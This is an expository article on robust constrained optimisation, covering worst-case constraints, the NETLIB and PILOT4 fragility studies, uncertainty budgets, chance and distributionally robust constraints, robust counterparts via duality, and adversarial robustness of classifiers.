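# Robust constrained optimisation: constraints that must hold under worst-case perturbations

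## Constrained problems and the effect of small errors in their data

Robust constrained optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for problems whose data may be slightly wrong. The aim is to find the best decision within certain limits, but the numbers that describe those limits come from measurements, forecasts or estimates. A robust decision must therefore respect the limits for every error within a range that the modeller fixes in advance. Engineers and operations researchers developed the theory from the 1970s onwards to design trusses and antennas and to plan production. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same mathematics to neural networks, whose outputs can flip after a change to the input too small for a person to notice.

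### The parts of a constrained problem

A constrained problem starts from a decision x, usually a list of numbers: how much of each product a factory will make, say, or how thick each bar of a bridge will be. An objective f(x) gives the cost of each decision, and constraints rule some decisions out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2020), in *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization*, write the general form as

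minimise f(x) subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0.

Most limits can be rearranged into this form ("at most 10 tonnes of steel" becomes steel − 10 ≤ 0), and maximising a profit is the same as minimising its negative. A feasible point is a decision that satisfies all the constraints, and the optimum is the feasible point with the lowest value of f. If f and every gᵢ are linear, the problem is a linear program, the most widely used type. The coefficients in f and the gᵢ are the problem's data, and the nominal problem is the one in which the solver treats those data as exact.

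A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1−t) f(y) for every t between 0 and 1. A bowl is convex, a dome is concave (its negative is convex), and a linear function is both. If no small step from a point in a bowl leads downhill, that point is the lowest overall, so a method that checks only nearby points still finds the minimum. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski place the border between solvable and unsolvable problems at convexity, because the work needed for a convex problem grows moderately with its size, while for non-convex problems in general it grows prohibitively fast.

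A robust problem contains both a minimisation over decisions and a maximisation over errors. Minimising a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, is easy, but maximising one over a region in many dimensions can be very hard. The robust problem is therefore easier when the constraint function is convex in the decision and concave in the error, and the set of possible errors is convex. Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) start from these assumptions in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*.

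An error in the data is called a perturbation, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the absolute value of the largest entry in magnitude. A norm ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. The ℓ₂ ball is round, and the ℓ∞ ball is a box. The same perturbation can be small in one norm and much larger in the other. For example, a perturbation that shifts each of 10,000 numbers by 0.01 has ℓ∞ norm 0.01 and ℓ₂ norm 1.

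Two tools for handling constraints come up throughout the subject. The Lagrangian folds the constraints into the objective,

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

and the weights λᵢ are the multipliers. If x breaks constraint i, raising λᵢ makes L as large as one likes. If x is feasible, the largest value that L can take over all multipliers is f(x) itself. Minimising over x the maximum over λ therefore gives back the original problem. In a well-behaved convex problem the multiplier at the optimum is also a price: λᵢ is the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as someone loosens constraint i. A constraint with room to spare has multiplier zero, because loosening it further gains nothing.

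The other tool is the projected gradient step. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so a minimiser moves against it, from x to x − η∇f(x), where η is a small step size. If that step leaves the permitted region, the projection moves the point to the nearest permitted one, and the procedure repeats. A maximiser steps to x + η∇f(x) instead and projects in the same way. For norm balls around zero, the projection takes very little computation. In the ℓ∞ case it clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, and in the ℓ₂ case it shrinks any vector longer than ε to length ε.

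### Why an optimum has no room for error

If a linear program's objective is not constant, its optimum lies on the boundary of at least one constraint, where g equals zero, because if every constraint had slack, some small move would lower the objective without violating any of them. (A curved objective can have its minimum in the interior, but then the constraints don't affect the answer.) Unless g is insensitive to errors in that constraint's data, an error in one direction leaves some slack and an error in the opposite direction violates the constraint, however small the error. If both directions are equally likely, such a constraint fails about half the time, and ten of them with independent errors all hold in about one draw in a thousand.

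A simple example is to maximise x subject to ax ≤ 10, where a is nominally 1 but could lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The nominal solution is x = 10, but if a is 1.1, the left side is 11, which exceeds the limit by 10%. To be safe for every a in the interval, x must satisfy the constraint at the worst value of a, which is 1.1 for positive x. This gives x = 10/1.1, or about 9.09. The objective is then about 9% lower than in the nominal solution, whatever a turns out to be. If a is 0.9, the robust solution uses only 8.18 of the 10 units available.

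The worst error depends on the decision x. When x is negative, ax is largest at a = 0.9. The formula x + 0.1|x| gives the largest value of ax for either sign of x.

In this example, a 10% error in the data causes a 10% overshoot, which an engineer might cover with an ordinary safety margin. In larger problems, the overshoot can be far greater.

### The NETLIB study

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski (2000) measured the effect of small data errors on 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs used to test solvers. Netlib's table lists both small problems, such as AFIRO (28 rows and 32 columns), and much larger ones, such as 80BAU3B (2,263 rows and 9,799 columns).

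They had to decide which coefficients might be wrong. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes their rule, which exempted all coefficients in equality constraints. It also exempted any coefficient in an inequality that equals a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, since a 1 or a 0.5 probably reflects the structure of the model. They treated all other coefficients, such as −8.598819, as measured or estimated quantities accurate to three or four digits. They solved each problem with the commercial solver CPLEX, then randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01% and checked whether the nominal optimum still satisfied the constraints.

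In 13 of the 90 problems, it broke some constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) add in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in 6 of the 13 and reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4. Roos and den Hertog (2017) report in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* that the number of problems with a severe violation rises to 27 when the errors are 1%.

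One row of PILOT4 shows where the amplification comes from. The problem has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, and constraint 372 requires a certain sum to be at least 23.387. At the nominal optimum the sum meets this bound with equality. It gets there by cancellation: one positive term of about 104,958, whose coefficient is exactly 1, and seven negative terms that add up to about −104,935. An error of 0.1% in the coefficients of the negative terms, all in the bad direction, moves the sum by about 105. That is roughly 450% of the bound. The errors need not conspire, either. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drew them independently and uniformly within ±0.1%, the constraint failed in half of 1,000 draws, and in 18% of them it failed by more than 150% of the bound. (Their 2002 survey prints 0.01% for this row. The arithmetic works only with 0.1%, the figure in the original paper.)

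Ben-Tal and colleagues report that, at an error level of 0.1%, the robust optimum's objective value was less than 1% worse than the nominal one for every problem in the collection. The gap widens as the errors grow. Roos and den Hertog point out that some of the robust solutions in the study were up to 10% worse than the nominal ones, and that in extreme cases no decision satisfies the constraints under every perturbation.

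The study infers that a coefficient is uncertain from how the number looks, but a coefficient with seven decimals could still be exact. Even so, 13 of the 90 problems, about one in seven, reached the 50% mark at the 0.01% level. That failure rate is hard to dismiss, because errors of this size are far smaller than those in most measurements, and users can't tell from an ordinary solver's output which problems are fragile.

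Engineering designs can fail in the same way. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimised an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, choosing a weight for each ring to keep the response low in unwanted directions. The nominal design reduced that unwanted response to 0.018. With random errors of 0.1% in the weights, the response was between 97 and 536 in a sample of 100 antennas, on a scale where the wanted signal is about 1. These errors arise in carrying out the decision rather than in the data, but they can be treated as data errors because building (1 + ξ)x instead of x has the same effect as multiplying the coefficients of x by 1 + ξ. A robust design kept the unwanted response near 0.065 under the same errors. This is more than three times the nominal design's response without errors, so robustness worsened the objective far more here than in the NETLIB problems.

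Robustness worked out better for their truss, a frame of thin bars. The nominal frame was as stiff as possible under its intended load, but a stray load one hundredth the size deformed it 17 times as much. The robust frame lost only about 0.2% of performance under the intended load and stayed almost equally stiff under stray loads one tenth the size of the intended load.

### From Wald's rule to robust optimisation

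The principle of judging a decision by its worst outcome is much older than these experiments. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in work published between 1939 and 1950. Under his maximin rule, a decision-maker finds the lowest payoff each option could yield and picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest. One can read the rule as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and Nature, having seen the move, chooses the most damaging state of the world. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can be very cautious, and critics have objected to this ever since.

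Ben-Tal and Nemirovski credit A. L. Soyster with bringing worst-case reasoning to linear programs in 1973. Soyster let each coefficient range over its own interval, independently of the others, and the robust problem was still a linear program. The model's weakness is that it guards against every coefficient taking its most harmful value at once, which almost never happens when errors are random.

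The subject took its present shape in the late 1990s, with work by Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret and by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), who extended the worst-case requirement from linear to general convex problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* focuses on hard constraints, which must hold whatever the data turn out to be. It lets the coefficients vary together inside an ellipsoid, which leaves out the extreme corners of Soyster's box, and shows that solvers can still handle the resulting problem.

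An alternative is to put a probability distribution on the errors and tolerate a small chance of failure. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that such probabilistic guarantees make good sense where errors are random and the same decision recurs many times, as in a call centre. For a problem like PILOT4, they object that the distribution may be meaningless, because the true coefficients are fixed but not known exactly. A planner can honestly claim only that they lie within some interval around the recorded values.

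### Neural networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, θ. It passes an input x through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and then applies a simple non-linear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. An image classifier produces a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. A loss function turns the scores into a number that is low when the correct label scores well. Training uses gradient steps to lower the average loss over a set of examples. In optimisation terms, θ is the decision and the examples are the data.

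Small changes to an input can also make a trained network give the wrong output. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example for an input x with true label y as a point x + δ where the norm of δ is at most ε and the network's output at x + δ is not y. For ordinary networks, such a δ often exists even when ε is tiny and the network is highly accurate on unaltered inputs, a puzzle researchers have worked on since about 2014.

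A linear approximation explains much of this effect, through a calculation similar to the one for constraint 372. Suppose that near x the score of the correct label is roughly a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. If every entry of x may change by up to ε, the score falls most when each entry moves against the sign of its weight, and the drop is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers. With weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.01 per entry, the score drops by about 15. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.04, because they nearly cancel.

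This gap between random and worst-case errors is the main difference from the older examples. PILOT4's bad row has seven uncertain terms that matter, and random errors do almost as much damage there as the worst ones. An image has so many entries that the worst perturbation can be hundreds of times more harmful than a typical one, so a network may pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against a δ found by search. Ordinary training does nothing to rule this out, because it lowers the loss at the training examples and places no requirement on the points around them.

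The norm ball is a modelling choice, as the interval for a was in the one-variable example. Zhao calls it a threat model, a statement of what an adversary may do, and warns against treating it as a full account of which images look alike. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a person but can lie far outside any small ℓ∞ ball around the original, so a network that gives the right answer throughout the ball may still get the shifted photograph wrong.

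## What it means for a constraint to hold against every perturbation

Let g(x,u) be a constraint function that depends on both the decision x and the perturbation u, and let U be the uncertainty set, the set of perturbations that the modeller has chosen to guard against. The robust constraint is

g(x,u) ≤ 0 for every u in U.

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, write the general problem as choosing a decision x to minimise f(x) subject to m constraints, each requiring gᵢ(x,uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every uᵢ in Uᵢ. A decision that satisfies all of them is robust feasible.

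Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) explain in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that the definition rests on three assumptions. First, the decision-maker must fix the numbers in x before learning the actual data. Second, the constraints are hard, so no violation inside U is acceptable, however small or unlikely. Third, the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only if the data fall inside U. Robust feasibility therefore does not guarantee that the constraints hold under a perturbation just outside the set.

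### From infinitely many constraints to one maximum

For a fixed x, let φ(x) be the inner maximum, the largest value of g(x,u) over U. Then x satisfies the robust constraint exactly when φ(x) ≤ 0, and the proof takes two lines:

- If g(x,u) ≤ 0 for every u in U, then the largest of these values is at most 0.
- If the largest value is at most 0, then every other value, being no larger, is at most 0 too.

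(A largest value exists if g is continuous in u and U is closed and bounded. Otherwise the least upper bound takes its place, and the argument is the same.)

There are two ways to write this requirement. In the earlier example, ax ≤ 10 with a anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the first is to write a separate inequality for each value of a, which gives infinitely many constraints on one unknown, x. A problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program, as Moritz Diehl (2026) explains in course slides on robust optimisation. The second is to write the single constraint x + 0.1|x| ≤ 10, whose left side is the inner maximum.

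No computer can work through every inequality in the list, although each one is simple. Checking the single constraint instead means evaluating φ, which in general requires solving an optimisation problem over u for each x. Postek and Shtern (2021), in *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation*, note that φ is convex whenever g is convex in x, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. However, φ may still have no convenient formula.

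### Why one failure settles the matter and many passes do not

If g(x,u) > 0 for even one u in U, then x is not robust feasible, and anyone can confirm this by evaluating g once at that u. Finding that the constraint holds at several tested perturbations does not show that it holds on the rest of U, unless the modeller knows how g behaves between the tested points.

Suppose that, for the decision under test, g(x,u) = 1 − 1000|u − 0.55|, with u anywhere between 0 and 1. At the eleven values u = 0, 0.1, ..., 1, g is −49 or lower, so the decision looks safe. But at u = 0.55, g is 1, which violates the constraint. The values of u that violate it fill an interval of width 0.002, and 100 uniform random draws miss that interval entirely about 82% of the time. Diehl points out that replacing U with a sample is always optimistic, because it drops constraints and so allows decisions that the full set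 would exclude.

Testing a finite number of perturbations can prove that g ≤ 0 throughout U if we also know how fast g can change. If g never changes by more than K per unit of distance, and every u in U lies within distance h of a tested point where g ≤ −Kh, then g ≤ 0 throughout U. This is practical with one or two uncertain numbers, but with twenty, a grid of ten values for each has 10²⁰ points.

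Numerical methods rarely satisfy φ(x) ≤ 0 exactly, so they work to a tolerance. A decision is ε-feasible if φ(x) ≤ ε for every constraint (here ε limits the constraint's value and is not the radius of a norm ball). In the example, the left side can reach 10.01 when x = 9.1, so this decision is 0.01-feasible but not robust feasible. The tolerance is in the units of g, so dividing a constraint by 1,000 also divides its measured violation by 1,000, even though the decision is the same. If no violation is acceptable, the modeller can aim for φ(x) ≤ −ε, so that a solution that misses this target by up to ε still satisfies φ(x) ≤ 0.

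### A worst case in the objective

Perturbations can change the cost as well as the constraints. If f depends on u, a cautious planner wants the x whose highest cost over U is lowest. An extra variable t moves this worst case into a constraint:

minimise t over x and t, subject to f(x,u) − t ≤ 0 for every u in U.

For a fixed x, the smallest t that satisfies f(x,u) ≤ t for every u in U is the maximum of f(x,u) over U, so minimising t under this constraint minimises the worst-case value of f. This is called the epigraph form, after a function's epigraph, which is the set of points on or above its graph.

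For example, let x be a guess at an unknown number u between 0 and 1, with squared error (x − u)². To minimise the worst-case error, we minimise t subject to (x − u)² ≤ t for every u. The worst u is whichever end of the interval is further from x, so t must be at least x² and at least (1 − x)². The best choice is x = 1/2, with t = 1/4. We can move any uncertain objective into a constraint this way, so the theory can treat the objective as exactly known without loss of generality.

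The new constraint has its own worst perturbation. The u that gives the highest objective value may not tighten the other constraints, so the solution can guard against a combination of high objective value and tight limits that no single u produces.

### One perturbation for all constraints, or one for each

The same uncertain quantities often appear in several constraints. Gorissen and colleagues give a small example with constraints x₁ + d₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ + d₂ ≤ 0, where d₁ and d₂ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Because (d₁, d₂) can be (1, 0) or (0, 1), x₁ and x₂ must each be at most −1. Letting d₁ and d₂ range over [0, 1] independently would give the same limits, even though they could then both equal 1.

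Both constraints hold for every u exactly when constraint 1 holds for every u and constraint 2 holds for every u. Feasibility therefore depends only on the range of values that each constraint's own uncertain numbers can take, which is the projection of U onto those numbers. This is why the general problem above can give each constraint its own uᵢ and Uᵢ.

The maximum of a weighted sum of constraint functions can depend on whether they share one perturbation or each have their own. At x = (−1, −1), the sum of the two constraint functions is d₁ + d₂ − 2. Its maximum is −1 with a shared perturbation, but the separate maxima add up to 0. In general, the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. At x = (−0.5, −0.5), a perturbation can violate either constraint by 0.5, even though the shared maximum of the sum is exactly 0, which looks acceptable. The Lagrangian contains such a weighted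 sum. Postek and Shtern use the separate maxima in theirs, λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₘφₘ(x), so each constraint has its own perturbation.

### Averages over data

The same gap appears when the sum runs over data points. Suppose the loss is δ at one data point and −δ at another, where the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. If each point gets its own worst δ, both losses are 1, so their average is 1. If both points share the same δ, the losses cancel and the average is always 0. In general, the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average.

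For an image classifier, the average of the maxima lets the adversary compute a new δ for each image, while the maximum of the average requires the same δ for all of them. A network can withstand every δ that is applied to all images and still fail when δ is fitted to each one.

A robust constraint can apply to the average over the data or to every data point separately. Both versions are robust in the sense used here, since both take the worst perturbation at each point. Suppose the inner maximum is −0.2 at nine data points and 1 at the tenth. The average is −0.08, so a constraint on the average holds, although the tenth point violates its limit badly. With one constraint per point, the same decision violates the tenth constraint. An average suits a total, such as the emissions of a fleet of lorries. It doesn't suit the radiation dose to each patient, because low doses to other patients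 don't make up for a dangerous one.

### Deciding before or after the perturbation

A robust feasible x must satisfy the constraints for every u, so the same x has to work whichever u occurs. If x can be chosen after u is known, the attainable value can improve. People often confuse these two orders of choosing x and u when they say that a method "optimises for the worst case".

Gorissen and colleagues show the difference between deciding before and after the perturbation is known with the problem of maximising y₁ + y₂ subject to a₁y₁ ≤ 1 and a₂y₂ ≤ 1, where (a₁, a₂) can be any point in the disc of radius 1. If the decision comes first, y₁ must satisfy its constraint when a₁ = 1, and y₂ when a₂ = 1, so neither can exceed 1 and the best total is 2. If the decision-maker sees (a₁, a₂) first, the worst point is a₁ = a₂ = 1/√2, where y₁ and y₂ can both be √2 and the total is 2√2, or about 2.83.

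The improvement comes from the link between a₁ and a₂. If they could vary independently over [−1, 1], the point (1, 1) would be possible and the adaptive decision would also be worth only 2. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) cites a general result that adapting gains nothing in linear problems where each constraint has its own separate, closed and bounded uncertainty set.

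In their supply-chain example, two stores each have demand between 0 and 1, and each unit shipped costs 300. A plan fixed in advance costs 600. If total demand cannot exceed 1.5, the fixed plan still costs 600, because either store might need a full unit, but a plan that sets the final deliveries after demand is known costs 450. If instead demand at store 2 exceeds demand at store 1 by at least 0.5, store 1 never needs more than half a unit, and the fixed plan also costs 450. A link between uncertain quantities improves a fixed decision only if it narrows the range of the data within at least one individual constraint.

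Rewriting a constraint in a way that is harmless in the nominal problem can also accidentally change the order of events. The constraint (2 + u)x ≤ 1, with u between −1 and 1, requires x ≤ 1/3. Textbooks often turn such an inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable s ≥ 0, which gives (2 + u)x + s = 1. If s must be fixed before u is known, the equation can hold for every u only when x = 0. Here s must be allowed to vary with u, since it is only the gap between (2 + u)x and 1. Gorissen and colleagues therefore advise avoiding uncertain equations where possible.

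### Chance constraints and distributionally robust constraints

A robust constraint uses no probabilities, unlike a chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959. A chance constraint requires g(x,u) ≤ 0 to hold with probability at least 1 − α, where u follows a known distribution P and α is the tolerated risk. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that modellers seldom know P exactly and that, even when they do, expected losses over many uncertain quantities are very hard to calculate.

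A distributionally robust constraint lies between the two. The modeller specifies a set A of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and requires the constraint to hold with high enough probability under each of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* covers a related version that limits the worst-case expected value instead of a probability. Written as a constraint, this is E_P[g(x,u)] ≤ 0 for every P in A.

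The three requirements limit x differently even for ax ≤ 10. Let α be 5%. For the chance constraint, let a be normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.02, so it exceeds 1.033 only 5% of the time. For the distributionally robust constraint, suppose only the same mean and standard deviation are known. The worst distribution then puts 5% of the probability at 1.087 and the rest just below 1. For the robust constraint, a can take any value up to 1.1.

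| Constraint | Requirement | What the modeller must supply | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | P(g(x,u) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α | one distribution P | 9.68 |
| Distributionally robust | P(g(x,u) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α for every P in A | a set A of distributions | 9.20 |
| Robust | g(x,u) ≤ 0 for every u in U | a set U of perturbations | 9.09 |

The other two rows are extreme cases of the middle row. If A contains a single distribution, the requirement is an ordinary chance constraint, as *ALSO-X#* (2023) notes. If A contains every distribution on U, the requirement is the robust constraint for any α below 1, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst u.

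When constraints only have to hold with a given probability, it matters whether the risk limit applies to each constraint or to all of them together. If ten constraints each hold with probability 95% and their errors are independent, all ten hold together only about 60% of the time. A standard remedy, described in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), is to give each constraint a share of the permitted risk, with the shares adding up to at most α. Robust constraints don't need this step, because if each one holds under every perturbation, they all hold together under every perturbation.

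### Is the worst case too cautious, and who chooses the set?

The most common complaint about robust constraints is that they give more protection than needed. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this to treating every perturbation in U equally, however unlikely, and considering only the worst one. Soyster's model is the extreme case, since its worst case requires every uncertain coefficient to err in the harmful direction at once. If 100 independent coefficients are each equally likely to err in either direction, the probability of this is below 10⁻³⁰.

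A related complaint is that the boundary of U is arbitrary. A modeller who finds 8.598 in a table has no obvious reason to include an error of 0.1% and exclude one of 0.11%, yet the optimal decision depends on where the boundary is set.

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim responded to the complaint that robust solutions are too cautious by introducing a budget of uncertainty, Γ. Each of L uncertain coefficients has an error ζᵢ, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and their uncertainty set contains only the errors for which |ζ₁| + … + |ζ_L| ≤ Γ. If Γ is a whole number, then in the worst case the Γ coefficients whose errors do the most harm reach their limits, and the others keep their nominal values. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and Γ = L gives Soyster's.

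The budget comes with a probability bound. If the errors are independent with mean zero, a decision that satisfies a linear constraint throughout this set violates it with probability at most

exp(−Γ²/(2L)).

Gorissen and colleagues give this formula alongside one for a round set, and the budget formula follows from the round one. If a linear constraint holds for every ζ in the box whose ℓ₂ norm is at most Ω, it fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). The absolute values of L numbers add up to at most √L times their ℓ₂ norm, so a budget of Γ = Ω√L covers the whole round set and protects at least as well. Substituting Ω = Γ/√L gives the budget bound, exp(−Γ²/(2L)). Bertsimas and Sim also proved a sharper bound. The round set is smaller, so it worsens the objective less for the same guarantee, but the budget set keeps a linear program linear.

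With 100 uncertain coefficients, a budget of 31 lowers the bound to 0.8%. If all the coefficients matter equally, the safety margin is then 31% of Soyster's. With 10,000 coefficients, 3% of Soyster's margin is enough for a 1% bound. With seven, the number of uncertain terms that matter in PILOT4's fragile row, the margin can't be reduced much, because the bound is still 3% even at the full budget of 7. Random errors of up to 0.1% violate that row's constraint by 125% on average, according to Stanford's *Lecture18 slides*.

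A constraint can hold 95% of the time even if the uncertainty set contains the true data much less often, because many perturbations outside the set do not violate it. Modellers often make the mistake of choosing a set that contains the true data 95% of the time, which is sufficient but makes the solution more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose that ten errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. A ball that contains them 95% of the time has radius 4.28. For a single linear constraint, a ball of radius 1.64 already gives 95% protection, although it contains the errors only about 1% of the time.

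Gorissen and colleagues make the same point with a ball that contains the errors half the time. Its radius is about 3.06, and the constraint then fails in roughly one case in 900. (They print a failure probability of 7 × 10⁻²¹, apparently because they used 9.3, the square of the radius, in place of the radius.)

A portfolio experiment by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis gives some evidence of how much performance is lost to caution in practice. They divided a portfolio among ten assets and cash, using 300 months of past returns, and traded expected return against the probability of a loss. The exact probabilistic formulation did best on the data it was built for, but its loss probability was at most 2 to 3% lower than that of the robust versions. Computing its eight solutions took 5.2 hours, while 600 robust ones took under ten minutes. After the researchers changed every return at random by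 up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio always beat the exact one. The budget-type set looked the most conservative at first, but the changes affected it least. This was a single random trial on one data set, though the researchers call the result typical.

Some of the performance that a robust solution loses under ordinary conditions can be recovered without weakening its guarantee. Several decisions may share the best worst-case value but perform very differently otherwise, and a solver that optimises only the worst case may return any of them. Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis proposed solving a second problem that optimises for the nominal data while holding the worst-case value fixed.

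One way to make the boundary of the uncertainty set less arbitrary is to choose it using data. Earlier methods used statistical tests or estimated quantiles to find a region that contains most of the probability, without considering the decision that would depend on it. In *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, Wang, Becker and colleagues (2024) fit the set to the decision. They calculate how the robust solution changes with the set's shape and size, then use gradient steps to lower the average cost over a family of related problems, while requiring the constraint to hold with a chosen probability. In portfolio and inventory experiments, their sets gave lower costs on new data than sets built without considering the decision. The probability guarantee is an average over the family, so the constraint can fail more often in a particular problem. The guarantee also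 assumes that future data follow the same distribution as past data.

The modeller still has to choose an acceptable failure rate, but that is easier to discuss with an engineer or a client than the radius of a set in 100 dimensions. The guarantees for the budget bound and the learned sets both assume random errors, so they do not apply against an adversary who picks u after seeing x. In that case, U has to come from a threat model.

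## When the worst case can be computed and removed

For some constraint functions and uncertainty sets, the inner maximum has a formula, or a short system of inequalities can take its place. The modeller can then write down a robust counterpart: a problem with finitely many ordinary constraints that admits exactly the robust feasible decisions. The constraint x + 0.1|x| ≤ 10 was a small example. A standard solver can handle a robust counterpart without ever searching for a worst perturbation. (Many papers also use the name for the original problem with infinitely many constraints.)

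### A linear constraint with coefficients in a norm ball

Let the constraint be a·x ≤ b, where a·x stands for a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The coefficients are a = ā + u, where ā is the nominal vector and the perturbation u can be any vector with norm at most ρ. Then a·x = ā·x + u·x. The first term does not depend on u, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes u·x largest.

Mathematicians call the largest value of u·x over the ball of radius 1 the dual norm of x, written ‖x‖\*. Over a ball of radius ρ the largest value is ρ times as big, so the robust counterpart is

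ā·x + ρ‖x‖\* ≤ b.

The dual norm depends on the shape of the ball. For a box, where ‖u‖∞ ≤ ρ, the extra term is ρ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), or ρ‖x‖₁, as in the earlier calculation for an image classifier. For a Euclidean ball, where ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ, the worst u points in the direction of x and adds ρ‖x‖₂.

Suppose the nominal coefficients are (2, 1), the radius is 0.5, the decision is x = (3, 2) and the limit is 10. The nominal value is 2·3 + 1·2 = 8. Over the box, the extra term is 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 2.5, so the worst case is 10.5 and the decision fails. Over the Euclidean ball, the extra term is 0.5 × √13, about 1.80, so the worst case is about 9.80 and the decision passes. The ball excludes the box's corner (0.5, 0.5), where both coefficients rise by the full 0.5.

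The box keeps a linear program linear, because a new variable yⱼ with −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ can replace each |xⱼ|. The ball produces a conic quadratic (or second-order cone) constraint, which requires the length of a vector that depends linearly on x to be at most a linear function of x. Solvers handle such constraints well, though less quickly than linear ones.

An ellipsoid is a stretched ball and gives the same kind of constraint. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, used a statistical argument to justify choosing it. If the coefficients a are random, a·x has a mean and a standard deviation that depend on x. Requiring the mean plus three standard deviations to stay below b is the same as requiring the constraint to hold for every a in an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the covariances of the coefficients. Engineers who apply a "three sigma" rule to a linear constraint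 are therefore solving a robust problem.

### The margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, computes the score w·x + c for an input x and outputs the sign of the score. Here the decision is θ = (w, c), and x is part of the data. If the true label is y, the classifier is right when the margin y(w·x + c) is positive. Adding a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to the input can lower the margin by ε‖w‖\* and no more, by the argument above. The classifier is therefore right throughout the ball exactly when

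y(w·x + c) > ε‖w‖\*.

We can reuse the earlier numbers with the roles exchanged. Let w = (3, 2), c = −6, x = (2, 1) and y = +1, so that the margin is 2. With ε = 0.5, a box perturbation can lower the margin by 2.5, which flips the label, but a Euclidean one can lower it by only 1.80. The radius at which errors become possible is the margin divided by the dual norm of w, which is 0.4 for the box and about 0.55 for the ball.

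Training can take the worst case into account exactly, too. Common losses fall as the margin rises, so the δ that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the worst-case loss at a training point is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + c) + ε‖w‖\*).

This is convex in w and c, so a solver can find the parameters with the lowest average worst-case loss.

Training a support vector machine means minimising the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of w. In their work on oracle-based methods, Ben-Tal and colleagues cite a result by Trafalis and Gilbert that protecting against input errors turns this problem into a conic quadratic program. They also cite Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who showed that the usual penalty, added to prevent overfitting, also protects the classifier against certain perturbations of the training data.

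### Polyhedral sets and linear programming duality

Many uncertainty sets are polyhedra, described by a list of linear inequalities Du ≤ d, such as a range for each coefficient and a limit on their sum. The largest value of u·x over such a set usually has no closed formula, but linear programming duality provides a substitute.

Give each inequality in the list a multiplier zₖ ≥ 0, and choose the multipliers so that the weighted sum of the left sides equals u·x for every u. In symbols, Dᵀz = x. The same weighted sum of the right sides, d·z, is then an upper bound on u·x over the whole set. Duality guarantees that the best choice of multipliers makes the bound equal to the maximum (if the set is non-empty and bounded). The robust constraint therefore holds exactly when some z satisfies

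ā·x + d·z ≤ b, Dᵀz = x, z ≥ 0.

The counterpart does not need to minimise d·z, because if any z satisfies the system, the smallest d·z is also low enough. The solver treats both x and z as variables and searches for a pair that satisfies the system.

In the two-coefficient example, we can add the condition u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.6 to the box of radius 0.5. At x = (3, 2), the quantity to bound is 3u₁ + 2u₂. This equals u₁ + 2(u₁ + u₂), which is at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.7. The multipliers are 1 for the limit on u₁ and 2 for the limit on the sum. The perturbation (0.5, 0.1) attains 1.7, so the bound is exact. The worst case is therefore 9.7, and the decision satisfies the constraint.

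The multipliers form a certificate that anyone can check by adding up inequalities. They also make it unnecessary to enumerate the corners of the perturbation set. A box in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 corners, any of which might be the worst perturbation for some x, but 40 inequalities describe the box, so 40 multipliers are enough.

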